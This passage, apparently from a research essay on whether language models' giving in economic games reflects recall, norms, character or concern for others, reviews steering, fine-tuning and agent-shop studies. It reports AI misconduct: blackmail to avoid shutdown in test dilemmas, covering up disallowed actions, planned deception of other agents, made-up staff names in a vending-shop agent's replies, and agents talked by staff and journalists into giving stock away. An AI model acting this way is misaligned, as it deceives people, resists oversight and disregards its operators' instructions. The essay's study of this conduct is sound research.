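where α sets the size and direction of the push. Suppose that a layer had two numbers instead of 4,096, that the prompt produced (2, 1), and that the vector was (0.5, −1). With α = 1 the activity becomes (2.5, 0), with α = −1 it becomes (1.5, 2), and with α = 0 nothing changes. Later layers then carry on from the altered numbers.

In the dictator game, positive values of α concentrated the model's answers on an even split, and negative values moved them towards zero. The same vector also worked in games that were not used to make it, raising or lowering offers in the ultimatum game, contributions in a public goods game, and gifts in dictator games with multipliers from 0.1 to 10. In the trust game, a player with $100 decides how much to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% on average without steering, 43.2%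 with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1.

This is evidence against the simplest kind of recall, in which the model has stored one answer for one famous game. We wouldn't expect a vector that only strengthened the memory "dictators give half" to affect investments in the trust game. But all these games come from the same research literature, so the vector might still represent something like "what generous participants do in economics experiments".

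Without steering, the model gives away $46.40 in the dictator game, where each dollar is worth a dollar to the other player, but sends only $16.40 in the trust game, where each dollar triples on the way and some may come back. A player who cares about the recipient should not do this. Even an inequality-averse player would send $25 if she expected nothing in return, and more if she expected something. The most likely reason for the low figure is the wording, since the dictator prompt uses the word "divide" and the trust prompt uses "send". Such sensitivity to wording fits a cued norm much better than a disposition to care about others.

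### What the arithmetic puzzles rule out

A vector could change gifts merely by raising or lowering every number the model gives. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three short puzzles with whole-number answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The vector barely changed the answers.

So the vector doesn't shift numbers in general. But the puzzles have correct answers and don't involve dividing anything, so they leave other explanations open. A better control would ask the model to divide 100 marbles between two jars when nobody cares how many go in each. If positive steering moved the split towards 50 and 50, the vector would represent splitting things evenly, whether or not anyone benefits. This control is needed because Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 weighed itself against a stranger much as it weighed meat against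 tomatoes.

Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to two similar tasks that involve no other person. In one, the model divides $100 between money today and an investment that pays 10% after a year. In the other, it divides $100 between keeping the money and a gamble that doubles it or loses it. They relate the results to evidence that people's attitudes to risk, waiting and other people are correlated. If the vector changes choices in these tasks, the explanation could be correlated preferences or a preference for the middle of the range.

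The most useful addition to the dictator games would be a multiplier of zero, so that the recipient gets nothing however much the model sends. If the steered model still sent $50, the vector would be strengthening the act of giving rather than concern for the recipient.

### A vector made from everyday dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made a steering vector for altruism without using any games. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as donating to charity, helping coworkers and volunteering. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers so that the researchers could discard pairs in which the instructions hadn't worked. The vector is the average difference in the model's activity at layer 20 of 28 between the altruistic answers and the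 others.

Without steering, Qwen gave away an average of $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. With the vector at three times its normal size, it gave up to $55. This is stronger evidence against recall than the transfer between games in Llama, because dilemmas about coworkers look nothing like an economics experiment. A push towards even splits also wouldn't explain a gift of more than half. One reason for caution is that Qwen 2.5 7B worked out both players' payoffs correctly in only 5% of trials in Ma's 2024 study. That study used more complicated instructions, but it's hard to test whether a model cares about the effects of a gift if it can't reliably calculate them.

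Negative steering made the model slightly more selfish at first, but when the steering exceeded twice its normal size, the model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. However, strong steering in either direction also made the model repeat itself, contradict its own reasoning and sometimes switch between English and Chinese. Offers may therefore have risen under strong negative steering because the model had stopped working properly.

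Steering changed the wording of the answers as well as the size of the gifts. In the dictator game, "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer under strong negative steering, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times under strong positive steering. Use of "kind" rose from zero under strong negative steering to 1.1 times per answer under strong positive steering.

But steering sometimes affected the model's words more than its choices, or moved the two in opposite directions. In the apology game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. As steering increased, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of the model's altruism tripled while the payment rose by only half. In trust games where the other player had already betrayed the model, more steering with a separate vector for forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving but its choices less so.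 Someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that the vector worked. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the other player and point to the possible gains from investing.

Sun and Zhang also made a vector for expecting altruism from other people. It had a larger effect than the first vector on the model's predictions of what another player would give, so the model seems to represent its own generosity at least partly separately from other people's. If a model imitated people by predicting what they usually give and giving that amount, we would expect one representation to control both the gift and the prediction. The partial separation is modest evidence against this kind of imitation, though a model playing a kind character in an unkind world would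 need the same separation.

### Vectors from currency trading and from past choices

Cook and colleagues built their control vectors from the foreign-exchange version of the dictator game, in which most models kept everything. They paired prompts that described the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" with prompts that described it as "a fair and equitable agent", and took the difference in the model's activity. In the ordinary dictator game, applying the vectors in one direction moved Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 2 towards giving nothing, and applying them in the other moved these models towards an even split. Even Gemma 3, which had given nothing in the ordinary game, moved towards an even split when they applied the vector at extreme strength.

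The vectors had only a slight effect on the currency task, which Cook and colleagues attribute to how strongly its wording encourages models to maximize profit. Their results show that something carries over from the currency task to the dictator game, but it could be the instruction to be "fair and equitable", which was in the prompts that produced the vectors. A model told to be fair has an obvious answer in a dictator game, which is to give half, but not in the currency task. An assistant's habit of giving fair-looking answers would also predict this pattern.

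Ma derived a "decision vector" from differences in a model's own choices, without naming any trait. In 1,000 dictator games, Llama 3.1-8B played a man or woman aged between 20 and 60 who could transfer up to $20. The prompts also varied whether the dictator could take money as well as give it, and whether the two players would meet afterwards. The model worked out the payoffs correctly in 571 games, and in those it gave either nothing (35%) or half (65%). To get the vector, Ma subtracted the model's average activity when it gave nothing from its average activity when it gave half.

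For each factor in the prompt, such as gender, Ma made a similar vector, v, and removed whatever it had in common with the other factors. The next step was to keep only the part that lies along the decision vector, D:

projection = (v · D / |D|²) D.

Adding a scaled version of this projection to the model's activity can substantially change how the factor relates to the gift. But the part in brackets is a single number, so within a layer every projection is the same vector, D, scaled or reversed. Injecting "the effect of gender" and injecting "the effect of age" therefore differ only in the size and direction of the push along D. The method measures how strongly each factor lines up with giving, but steering with the result can't show that gender changed the choice rather than simply a push towards "10".

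The decision vector has a similar limitation. A model must represent that it is about to print "10", so a vector that separates games ending in "10" from games ending in "0" may capture only the upcoming answer, not the reason for it.

### When altruism means accepting an offer

How meaningful a steering result is depends on the examples used to build the vector. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared three ways of changing the behaviour of Llama-3.3-70B: prompts, individual features from a sparse autoencoder, and directions found by probes. For altruism, they used the responder's side of the ultimatum game, with offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100.

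The model normally began accepting offers above about 30. Telling it to be altruistic lowered this threshold to about 10. Showing it worked examples and varying how many ended in acceptance moved the threshold between roughly 10 and 40, while steering with a probe moved it between about 30 and 60. For this trait, careful prompting did about as well as changing the model's internal activity. Steering had a clearer advantage in a gambling task. Describing the model as "barely risky" did nothing and "slightly risky" made it accept terrible bets, but changing the strength of two features shifted its choices gradually.

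Fan and colleagues labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism" when they trained the probe. But a player who cares only about money would also accept every positive offer. The direction they found could as easily represent self-interest, or just the answer "accept". Since the model accepts large offers and rejects small ones, a probe could also predict many of its choices from the size of the offer.

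Their list of active features is more useful for the question of recall. Without steering, the strongest features in the ultimatum game had labels such as "Game theory concepts involving cooperation versus competition". A lower-ranked one was labelled "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". So the model's activity while it decides contains information about the kind of game it is playing and, apparently, about being in an experiment. Recall would require such information, but an active feature may have no effect on the choice. The labels may also be inaccurate, since Claude wrote them after looking at text that activated each feature. For example, when the researchers asked the same model for uses of a brick, its second strongest feature was labelled "The Russian word for brick".

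### A character to play, or concern for the recipient

Three of these vectors, from Llama, Qwen and the currency-trading prompts, came from telling the model what sort of decision maker to be. The difference in activity between "generous" and "selfish" therefore includes everything the model associates with a generous person, and the recipient may be a small part of that. The change in vocabulary from "utility" to "kind" looks like a change of character. The arithmetic puzzles can't rule out such a change, because a generous person and a selfish one would give the same price for the ball.

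Researchers could test whether the vector represents a character by applying it to tasks where nobody gives anything up but the two characters would still respond differently. They might ask the steered model to describe its ideal weekend, write a complaint to a landlord or continue a diary. If the "generous" vector produced warmer diaries and gentler complaints, it would be safer to call it a character vector than an altruism vector.

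That wouldn't rule out a disposition, since concern for the recipient could be a stable trait of the Assistant character. It would then matter whether those features are active when nobody has asked for generosity. Sun and Zhang partly answer this for Qwen. Without instructions, Qwen's activity along their altruism vector was about the same as after instructions to be selfish, which fits its usual gift of $15. The same measurement would be easy to make in Llama. Llama's ordinary gift is within three dollars of its "generous" one, so the character explanation predicts that its ordinary activity will also be much closer to "generous" than to "selfish".

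### What happens when nobody intervenes

Steering shows that changing a model's internal activity can change how much it gives, but not that the same activity causes giving when nobody interferes. Alcohol can make a quiet person talkative, but that doesn't mean talkative people have been drinking. Similarly, a vector that raises Qwen's gift from $15 to $55 may work through a mechanism that plays no part in the original $15.

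There are also practical reasons for doubt. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites studies in which steering vectors were of limited use, had harmful side effects and generalised poorly to situations unlike those that produced them. Fan and colleagues note that strengthening one feature too much can accidentally activate others, because the dictionary doesn't separate concepts perfectly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their features may capture only part of how the model chooses.

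Removing features would be a more direct test than adding them. A researcher could give Llama the ordinary prompt, with neither "generous" nor "selfish" in it, and hold the features that are stronger under "generous" at their average level in unrelated text. Steering with a negative α does more than remove features, because it pushes the model towards selfishness. For comparison, the researcher should do the same to random features from the same layers with similar typical strength. If the gift stayed near $46, the "generous" features probably don't produce ordinary sharing, although a network can sometimes make up for a missing part by another route. If the gift fell sharply, ordinary sharing would depend on them.

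A sharp fall would not establish what the features do, because removing a feature for "half" would also stop a model from answering "half". It would help to repeat the removal in the scanner task, where nothing suggests an even split. If the model also stopped helping the clerk, Dalia, the features would be doing more than applying the usual rule for dividing a pot.

Researchers could test whether recall explains sharing by suppressing the model's recognition of the game. During an ordinary dictator game, they could turn down the features that Fan and colleagues found for game theory and research studies, then ask the model what experiment the task resembles to confirm that it no longer recognises the game. The model should still be able to say what each player would receive. A large change in its gift would support recall. If the gift stayed at half, that would count against recall but not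 against a cued norm, since the prompt would still contain "divide" and "another player".

The most informative experiment would look for the recipient's payoff. A probe could check whether the model's activity contains that number, but success alone would not show that the model uses it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that identified an opponent's past behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma from the activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with perfect accuracy at every layer. The paper explains that each opponent had either always cooperated or always defected, so the two sets of prompts were perfectly separable by construction. The result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or keeps track of a more complicated history.

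A probe for the recipient's payoff would therefore need prompts in which that payoff varies independently of everything else. A game with two fixed options, like those Leng and Yuan used, would suit this well. The recipient's amount should be the largest number in some prompts and the smallest in others, and its position should vary. The researcher would then test the probe on prompts with different stories, including some without any words about sharing.

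The next step is to edit the representation itself, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did with a model's representation of the Othello board. Suppose the model chooses an option that leaves the other player with $80. The researcher leaves the prompt alone but edits the model's activity so that it represents this payoff as $0. If the model now switches to the other option, as it does when the prompt itself gives the payoff as $0, its choice depends on its representation of the other player's payoff. A kind character's choice would also depend on this, but a habit of splitting evenly would not. If the model makes the same choice as before, yet answers "$0" when asked what the other player would receive, it represents the payoff without using it to decide.

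## Changing what the model was trained on

If a model gives half because it was trained on examples of people giving half, then a model trained on examples of people giving a fifth should give a fifth. Researchers can test this because they choose the training examples. But a change in the amount given wouldn't show that the model is only imitating, since a disposition to care about others would also have come from the training text and would change with it. It matters more whether the new examples change the model's behavior only in similar situations or also change how it treats recipients in tasks absent from its training text.

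### Before and after post-training

Developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. If sharing is a habit learned from being trained as an assistant, the base model, saved before that training, should give little, and the post-trained model should give more.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven model families: the base model, a version trained on example replies, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Three copies of a checkpoint played together for 200 rounds and could see up to the last forty rounds. In the game closest to a dictator game, each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. The table shows how often the models did so.

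| Benefit to others per point given up | Base | After example replies | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 53% | 13% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 13% | 9% |

This is the opposite of what the assistant-habit explanation predicts, but I wouldn't conclude that post-training makes models selfish. The base models' figure hardly changes when the benefit to others falls by more than half, and it is close to what random choice between two options would produce. They don't choose randomly in every game (they joined a project that needed enough participants about 87% of the time), but 54% here is poor evidence of generosity. The prompts also gave players the goal of maximizing their long-run points, and a model trained to follow instructions should pursue that goal more closely than a base model.

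Repeated play also lets one refusal lead to others. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave the models scripted records of past play, told them this was the last round and asked for a single decision. Cooperation in the same game then averaged 61% across the three stages. Even if the base models always cooperated, the post-trained models must have averaged more than 40%, far more than in the table. Much of the collapse therefore seems to come from copies reacting to each other. Showing the models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation across six games by about 8 and 11 percentage points at the two post-trained stages, and by about 1 point in the base models.

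One result gives some support to the idea that sharing is an assistant habit. In one-shot public goods games, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 percentage points more often than those trained only on example replies. The difference disappeared in repeated play. A dictator game is also an isolated question with no history, so this later training may make a model look generous there too.

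Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether a model predicts people's decisions better before or after post-training. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and it also predicted better in the first round of the longer games.

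Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models to predict normative behaviour. "Normative" here covers both what people approve of and what game theory recommends. These differ in a dictator game, where people approve of giving half and game theory recommends giving nothing, so we can't tell from the study whether post-training makes models give more or less. The study also measures models' predictions rather than their own choices.

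Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the base and post-trained versions of the same model in an ordinary dictator game. The base model would need an opening to continue, such as "Participant 31 received $100 and gave the other player $". The type of document would matter, since a laboratory record might bring out the published peaks at zero and half, while a children's story might bring out half every time. A researcher should therefore use many kinds of document and give both versions the same ones. When Shapira and colleagues ran a similar check on their own result, giving both versions identical prompts, base models still won about five to one.

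### Tracing an answer to its sources

Outsiders can't see the training text of most models. AllenAI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, so a researcher can search it for descriptions of the dictator game and see which results appear beside them. OLMo 2 is a good candidate for this search because it shared evenly in Cook and colleagues' ordinary game but not in the foreign-exchange version.

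A corpus search is most useful for testing recall. Suppose the researcher invents a version in which a quarter of the gift arrives and the recipient already has $60, and finds nothing like it in the corpus. If OLMo's gifts still follow the recipient's payoff, the model can't be repeating a published result for that case. Finding a match proves less, because even if the corpus contains a hundred accounts of dictators giving half, the model could have learned to say "half" from the far more numerous passages about sharing cakes and splitting restaurant bills. Searches for exact words also miss paraphrases and translations.

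Influence methods estimate how much an answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. For a document d and an answer a, the estimate is

influence ≈ ∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d).

The first term is the direction that would make answer *a* more likely, and the last is the direction in which document *d* pushes the model's parameters. *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final parameters, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves less. If the two directions agree after this weighting, the influence is positive.

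Suppose a model has two parameters, and moving them along (0.3, −0.1) makes "50" more likely. If we ignore the correction for curvature, a story about cutting a cake that pushes the parameters along (0.2, 0.1) has an influence of 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. A tax guide that pushes them along (−0.1, 0.4) has an influence of −0.03 − 0.04 = −0.07, so it makes "50" slightly less likely. A real model has billions of parameters, and the researcher has to approximate H.

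If the model's sharing comes from recall, the most influential training documents should be economics papers and summaries of them. If it comes from a cued norm, they should be passages about splitting things; if from a simulated character, stories about kind people; and if from an assistant habit, the dialogues used in post-training. If it comes from an other-regarding disposition, some of the influence should come from texts in which somebody considers what another person needs, including texts where nobody divides anything.

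Such a ranking would be suggestive at best. When thousands of documents teach the same lesson, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a tiny score. A story can also teach both a rule and a reason for it, as when a girl halves her bread because her brother is hungry. We can't tell from a high score which part the model learned. To find out, the researcher has to train models on stories that differ in only one of those parts.

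### Training a model to be generous or selfish

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can change how it plays strategic games. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on choices calculated from a formula for a self-interested player, and another on choices calculated for a moral player. A relatively small training set substantially changed the preferences they estimated from the models' choices, although the models' actions didn't always fit their stated beliefs.

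The moral player in this study differed from the selfish one only in the term of the formula that reflects what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The two terms for how a player feels about being behind or ahead of the other were zero for both. The moral player was therefore not an altruist, and a model can learn to cooperate from examples that give the other player's welfare no weight of its own.

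Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise fine-tuned a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. However, the preferences they measured in twelve models were inconsistent across prompts, which suggests that training a model to have a preference in one task is easier than showing that the preference holds in others.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about people instead of on games. They wrote matched sets of about 12,000 articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents about how people use AI. In one set, most users want to help others. For example, a researcher reviews the literature hoping to make it accessible to the public. In another, most users want to exploit others, and the researcher leaves out contrary evidence to mislead funders. They trained a separate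 copy on each set, then had the copies play the trust game with $10.

In another version, a random device decided how much came back. The table shows what the models sent after ten past exchanges that had returned very little.

| Who decides what to return | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device with the same record | $5.40 | $7.19 |

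In the device version, the other player still keeps whatever the device doesn't return. The model trained on text about exploiters therefore gave a stranger a large sum when the stranger did not decide how much to return. Its training seems to have changed its trust in people more than the weight it gave their payoffs. OLMo-3.1-32B only partly followed this pattern, since the copy trained on helpful users sent more than the other copy to the device as well as to a person.

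Kumar and colleagues also ran a dictator game in which gifts were tripled and the recipient couldn't give anything back. On average, the model trained on documents about helpful chatbot users gave more to a user of AI assistants than the model trained on documents about exploitative users did, though copies of the second model varied a lot between training runs. Expected repayment can't explain this difference. A simple rule learned from examples of sharing can't easily explain it either, because the training documents were about chatbot users rather than players dividing money.

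In a simulated fishery, five agents share a lake that stays full if each takes 10 tons a month. A single agent trained on exploitative users took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, before anyone had given it reason for distrust. In every run, it also privately planned that month to mislead the others. It had learned to exploit others as well as to expect exploitation. A looser kind of imitation, in which the model takes on the character of the people it read about, could explain this, but a direct check didn't support that explanation. Pushing the model's activity along directions for roles and traits changed its transfers in the trust game by at most nine cents.

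Other training barely affects how models divide things. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), training on replies that express particular reactions changed the share models claimed in a negotiation by less than two points. The same training changed how often they stopped after being told they were wrong by up to 14 points.

### How far narrow training spreads

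Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves well beyond that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Similarly, a model trained only to keep all the money in dictator games might also become callous when giving advice. That would suggest that its earlier giving was part of a broader character, which the training had changed as a whole.

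Later findings differ on how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so stopping earlier could often avoid it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement, since the same paper cites evidence that identical answers can get substantially different scores depending on the judge and the threshold. Measuring sharing in dollars doesn't require a judge, but a researcher would still have to check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the model's arithmetic.

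Researchers also disagree about why the effect happens. Some have found internal features for a misaligned persona, which suggests that the model infers what sort of character would write such code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues against explaining the effect by treating models like people, and attributes it to ordinary generalisation from the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict how badly a model would answer particular questions after fine-tuning by looking at its internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. The outcome therefore depends partly on what the model learned in earlier training. Fine-tuning on a few hundred selfish choices might change a model's behaviour well beyond sharing if it already associates keeping money with cruelty, but have little wider effect if it associates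 keeping money with playing a game well.

The most informative results on how good conduct spreads come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data, then tested them in fictional dilemmas. They measured how often each copy acted unethically to reach its goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

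| Additional training | Amount of text | Took the unethical option |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also discussing its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with values | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

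Training on thousands of examples of the right choice in situations much like the test had surprisingly little effect. Training on advice had a far larger effect with a tenth of the text, even though the AI was only advising a person who faced a dilemma, while in the test it had to act itself. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where training on similar dilemmas did not help. The quality of the advice mattered too. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

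Recall can't explain these results, because the developers finished pretraining the model before they published the dilemmas. A habit tied to the wording of the test can't explain them either, but a character the model learned can. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct depended on the name. Models trained on documents about the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

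A version for sharing would train a model to advise people on when and how much to help others, without mentioning money or how to divide things. The model would then do the scanner task, in which its choice affects when the clerk Dalia can go home. It would do the task once under its own name and once under another. If the training made it help Dalia only under its own name, a simulated character would be the better explanation.

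Research on emergent alignment could distinguish two motives that can lead to similar giving. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains models on four constitutions. One describes a virtuous agent, and another describes a subordinate agent that values obedience and its assigned function. Models trained on these two might both give generously to the user in a dictator game, the first out of kindness and the second out of deference. I expect them to differ when the recipient is a third person the user hasn't mentioned.

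Kutasov and colleagues caution that Claude might still act harmfully in situations their tests don't cover. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), of the same company, writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on larger models.

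A training method that reduces deception on one benchmark can also reduce it on another without changing anything else about the model, so the model may still misbehave elsewhere. Similarly, when a model has been trained to give in dictator games, it is safer to assume that it has learned only about those games until it also gives in tasks that look nothing like them.

### Two invented societies

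All of these experiments start from models that were already trained on a large part of the internet, where the usual share is half. A cleaner design would train small models from scratch on stories about invented societies. This is practical. *TinyStories* (2023) found that very small models trained only on simple synthetic stories can write fluent, consistent English. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) provides three million synthetic moral fables for training small models.

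In one society, anyone who finds something valuable gives a fifth of it to the next person they meet. In the other, they give half. The two sets of stories are otherwise identical. Both also contain three other kinds of text:

- In some stories, people help each other without dividing anything, by carrying water or warning of a flood, and stop when their help would do no good.
- In others, merchants count what is left after a bridge toll or a spillage. These teach the arithmetic, and nobody in them shares.
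- A few invented scholars report that people in a sharing experiment gave 35%, which neither society practises, so that recall has a number of its own.

A large language model would have to write the stories, and it would probably include some equal splits in the stories about the society that gives a fifth, so a program should check every division. After this pretraining, the researcher would briefly train each model as an assistant, using conversations in which nobody divides anything.

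The test then gives the model 100 beads and varies what happens to the beads it sends. The table compares a model that has learned only its society's rule with one that weighs the recipient's payoff. The second model has the logarithmic preferences used earlier, with a weight on the recipient's payoff that leads it to give the customary gift.

| Situation | Rule: a fifth | Rule: half | Weighs payoff: a fifth | Weighs payoff: half |
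|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient has nothing, all beads arrive | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Recipient has 20, all beads arrive | 20 | 50 | 4 | 40 |
| Recipient has 20, each bead becomes four | 20 | 50 | 16 | 47 or 48 |
| Recipient has 20, a quarter of the beads arrive | 20 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| No beads arrive | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row holds true regardless of which formula describes the model's concern. No story shows anyone withholding a gift because it would be lost, and the researcher can confirm that by searching the whole corpus. A model that withholds a gift for this reason has combined what it learned from the helping stories with what it learned from the merchants.

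A further test uses goods that the stories never mention, such as hours of lamp oil, and replaces words about sharing with a practical question about when to move the lamp to a neighbour's window. Another test describes the decision maker as unkind.

| Explanation | No beads arrive | Lamp oil, no sharing words | Decision maker is unkind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 35, if the prompt resembles the scholars' report | No steady amount | 35, if the prompt resembles the report |
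| Cued norm | 20 or 50, as in the stories | No steady amount | 20 or 50, as in the stories |
| Simulated character | Depends on whether the character would notice the loss | Depends on whether the character would notice the neighbour | Gives less |
| Assistant habit | The same fair-looking amount in both societies | Giving fades | Little change if the answer still has to look fair |
| Other-regarding disposition | Nothing | Moves the lamp when the neighbour would benefit | Changes little |

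Testing each model before and after its assistant training would help assess the explanation in the assistant-habit row. If the two societies' models gave 20 and 50 before that training but amounts similar to each other afterwards, the training would have replaced each society's norm, even though it contained no examples of sharing.

A negative result would be hard to interpret. A small model might keep sending beads into the river because it can't connect two kinds of story, which a larger model might be able to do. Training several sizes on the same stories would show whether giving becomes more sensitive to the recipient's payoff as models grow.

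No published experiment appears to have done all this. Kumar and colleagues come closest. They trained models on matched documents and tested them with a dictator game, but the documents differed only in what they said about people's motives, not about how much people share. They also started from a model already trained on text about the real world. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 arbitrary norms that are unlikely to appear in any training text, so a model that follows one must have learned it, but the models infer those norms from a community's conversations instead of learning them in training.

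A cheaper first step would be to fine-tune an existing open model on documents about the society that gives a fifth. In Kumar and colleagues' study, documents making up only 1% of the training text were enough to teach a model a claim about people's motives. Because the existing model already tends to give half, the researcher could see whether the new norm replaces that tendency everywhere or only when the prompt mentions beads.

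## Giving by agents that act for someone else

In a dictator game, a model divides money that exists only in the prompt. Companies now also use models as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, and let them work for weeks with real budgets, stock and customers. When such an agent gives something away, a real person receives it and somebody else usually pays for it.

### A shop in an office

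In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the first of two reports with that title, the model owned a vending machine, had the task of making a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

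The employees pressed the model for discounts, and it issued numerous discount codes, let customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Long records are useful partly because an experiment with a single question would have recorded the announcement as the model's policy.

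Some of the shop's losses didn't come from giving, however. The steepest came from metal cubes, which the model priced without research and sold for less than they had cost. The model also didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Neither generosity nor eagerness to please explains this, because the sale would have pleased the customer and made a large profit. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. This is the assistant-habit explanation, but poor bookkeeping also accounts for part of the losses.

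The prompt described the model as the shop's owner, but the people who had set up the shop bore the losses. When the model gave away a tungsten cube, they paid for it, whether or not they approved, so the gift doesn't count as behavioural altruism by the model.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a more successful shop. Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models, made the purchase price of every item visible, and had the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. They also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, to manage the first. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half.

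The manager was lenient. It turned down more than a hundred of the shop agent's requests to go easy on customers, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and in both cases the shop gave up all the revenue.

The pressure to stop discounting seems to have shifted some of the giving from discounts to refunds. We might expect this from a model that wants customers to do well, since a refund helps them as much as a discount does. We would also expect it from a model in the habit of saying yes, once customers had learned to ask for refunds. Some of the refunds may simply have been owed.

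Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the new procedures and tools and to firmer prompts, but adds that the staff had begun to tire of asking for deals. If the improvement came from seeing the purchase price, the earlier losses were mostly a bookkeeping problem. If the agent gave less because fewer people asked, its willingness to give may not have changed at all.

### Giving to whoever pushes

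Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, run by six models. The agents often gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it, so obedience to the owner can't explain those gifts. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, first offered a customer $1,000 of store credit for $1,000. When he told it to do the maths correctly, it raised the credit to $50,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent cancelled the orders after somebody asked whether the promotion was financially viable.

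The agents' false statements, more than their discounts or anything else in the shop records, suggest an assistant habit rather than concern for others. Andon Labs found that almost every case that resembled deliberate deception involved inventing something to please a customer. When one agent was asked who made sure that prices were fair, it described a pricing team and made up four names. The person asking gained nothing from this except a reassuring answer. Concern for customers gives a model no reason to invent names, but training that rewards satisfying replies might.

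In November 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried to break the shop in their own newsroom. According to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, the agent kept to its rules while a handful of people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all. After another cited an invented company rule, the agent cut every price to zero. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red. A newer model with a manager agent resisted for a while, but made everything free again after being shown forged board minutes.

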